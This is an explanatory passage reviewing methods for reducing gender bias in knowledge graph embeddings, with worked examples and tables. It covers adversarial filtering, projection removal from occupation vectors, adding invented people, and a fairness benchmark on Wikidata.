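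New classifiers trained on the filtered vectors predicted gender with an accuracy of 44% to 54%, which is close to guessing, although if the 44% is stable, reversing that classifier's answers would give 56%. Accuracy on occupations stayed at 48% to 49% for TransH but fell from 49% to between 41% and 44% for TransD, though Arduini and colleagues describe it as unharmed. They don't report whether the filtered vectors predicted occupations equally well for women and men.

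A filter can't completely hide gender and keep all the information about occupation, because occupation helps predict gender. In Wikidata, about 90% of nurses and 4% of engineers are women. For 100 nurses and 100 engineers in these proportions, guessing that every nurse is a woman and every engineer is a man would be correct for 186 of the 200 people. A perfect filter would therefore have to make nurses and engineers harder to tell apart. The loss of occupation information may have looked small in DBpedia because the classifier got about half of the occupations wrong even before the filtering.

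In *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings* (2020), Fisher, Mittal and colleagues use the adversary while training the embedding itself. Their person vectors are meant to be neutral on sensitive attributes by default, and the model adds the attributes back for predictions where the user allows them. A user might allow gender for "nun" but not for "banker". This fits the view in the group's 2019 paper that how to treat such words depends on the application. The 2020 paper reports only a small loss of accuracy, while Bourli notes that earlier adversarial filters by Avishek Bose and William Hamilton significantly reduced it.

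Filtering each person's vector may still miss gender information that comes from neighbouring entities. *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs* (2022) proposes a model that takes account of facts several links away while it builds the vectors. The model tries to remove bias from those facts as well as from the gender entities.

### Changing the job or the person

Bourli leaves people's vectors as they are and changes the occupations:

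new occupation = occupation − λ × (its projection onto the gender direction)

With λ at 0.5, the average projection of female-leaning occupations under TransE fell from 0.14 to 0.07, and with λ at 1 it fell to zero. Subtracting a vector's whole projection always leaves a projection of zero, even if the vector is random, so the zero is not evidence that the method works. The occupations also became equally similar to "male" and "female", which is expected for the same reason.

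For the 40 most gendered occupations, Bourli found that fully removing gender from the vectors reduced the share of tests with the correct answer in the top ten from 76% to 71% under TransE and from 79% to 77% under TransH. Partial removal brought more women into the top ten candidates for male-leaning jobs, and more men into those for female-leaning jobs. Bourli also ran a clustering test on the Freebase extract, for religion, nationality and ethnicity but not for gender. Many clusters of occupations were still unbalanced after Bourli removed 80% of the projection, which resembles Gonen and Goldberg's result for words.

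A job with no gender component can still favour women. In the dot-product version of TransE, an occupation's score is (person + relation) · occupation. Suppose the first coordinate is the gender direction and the second reflects other facts that differ between women and men, such as first names and sports teams. Suppose also that adding the relation puts the average woman at (0.5, 0.4) and the average man at (−0.5, −0.4), and that "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8). Nurse then scores 0.62 for the woman and −0.62 for the man, a gap of 1.24. Deleting the gender component moves nurse to (0, 0.8). Its projection on the gender direction is now zero, but it still scores 0.32 for the woman and −0.32 for the man, which is about half the original gap.

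Now suppose someone filters the vectors for people instead, so that the average woman and the average man have the same vector. Nurse then scores the same for both, and the gap disappears. But the vector for nurse hasn't changed, and its projection onto the gender direction is still 0.6. A projection test would show no improvement in this case and complete success in the other, although only the filter closed the gap. Comparing the predictions for women and men is a better check for either method.

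The choice also affects what else the embedding can do. Bourli objects that filtering people makes the embedding less useful when someone needs to know their gender, for example to fill in a missing entry. Filtering people can also change every prediction about a person, whereas changing an occupation affects only predictions that involve that occupation. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method is closer to Bourli's because it alters the job word, but it also alters almost every other word a writer might use about someone who does the job.

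### Adding invented people

Du and colleagues change the graph instead of the vectors. If an occupation has more men than women, they add up to 10,000 invented women to close half the difference, and they add men where women are the majority. Each invented person has only a gender and that occupation. They then retrain TransE and measure the group bias again (positive values indicate a male bias).

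| Occupation | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 0.0730 | 0.0432 | 41% |
| Physicist | 0.0216 | 0.0022 | 90% |
| Actor | −0.0767 | −0.0653 | 15% |
| Nurse | −0.0980 | −0.0916 | 7% |

The score for physicist fell by 90%, but it was small to begin with, and its absolute drop was smaller than the one for architect.

Nurse is the most revealing case. The graph has 36 male and 466 female nurses, so the rule adds 215 invented men and raises the male share from 7% to 35%, but the bias hardly changes. Du and colleagues take this as further evidence that the gender ratio is not the only cause. The invented men have no birthplace, relatives or other career, so they may shift the vector for "nurse" towards men without changing whatever makes the real male nurses hard to place.

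Balancing the numbers of men and women could increase a bias. Animator leans slightly female although 85% of the animators are men. The rule would add about 550 women, which would probably make it lean further female. Du and colleagues do not report a result for animator or say whether the invented people count towards the average errors after retraining. If they do, part of the improvement could come from the invented people's errors, while the errors for real people change little.

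Du and colleagues point out that adding invented people keeps all the original information, whereas their other method deletes the most influential triples. But the invented people are false entries, and a search for likely architects could return them. Radstok and colleagues avoided this by adding real women from the full graph, although their balanced data then biased TransE heavily towards women.

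### Fairness methods on Wikidata

*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) compared methods meant to make predictions fairer. Graph neural networks combine a person's profile with information from the people they are linked to, such as parents and siblings. These networks differ from TransE, but the benchmark is useful because it measures predictions instead of the position of a vector.

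In the Wikidata test, the networks predicted whether a person was a politician. Among the people with a recorded gender and label, 77% of the men and 21% of the women were politicians. The table gives results for one common type of network, with training stopped at the best accuracy. The gaps are differences between women and men in percentage points. The last two rows are calculated from the recorded counts, for comparison.

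| Method | Accuracy | Gap in share predicted to be politicians | Gap in share of politicians recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 67.1% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| FairGNN (trains against an adversary) | 66.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| FairDrop (deletes some links) | 66.7% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| NIFTY (varies profiles and links) | 67.8% | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Undersampling (leaves out some people) | 72.2% | 19.5 | 11.6 |
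| FairSIN (tries to neutralise gender) | 73.0% | 21.1 | 13.7 |
| "Politician" for everyone | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Every answer correct | 100% | 55.7 | 0 |

FairGNN has the smallest gaps, but its results are almost the same as those of a program that calls everyone a politician, which treats women and men alike only because it gives everyone the same label. The ordinary network, with no fairness method, is hardly better. FairSIN and undersampling, which are meant to reduce the gaps, do learn something about who is a politician, but they have the largest gaps.

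The gap between how often men and women are predicted to be politicians is a demographic parity gap, so it is not necessarily a fault. The gap between how often male and female politicians are recognised as such is more serious, because it concerns people who hold the same job. Across all the settings Sasaki tried on Wikidata, this second gap tended to grow with accuracy (a correlation of 0.65). Sasaki sees a trade-off between accuracy and fairness that is clearer in knowledge graphs than in the other graphs tested. Part of this trade-off may arise because a network has to learn to tell people apart before it can do so better for one gender.

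The choice of when to stop training also had a large effect. In the three knowledge graphs Sasaki tested (the other two used nationality instead of gender), it accounted for 49.5% of the explained variation in the recognition gap, compared with 48.3% for the choice of fairness method. Much of a removal method's apparent success after one training run could therefore be due to when training stopped.
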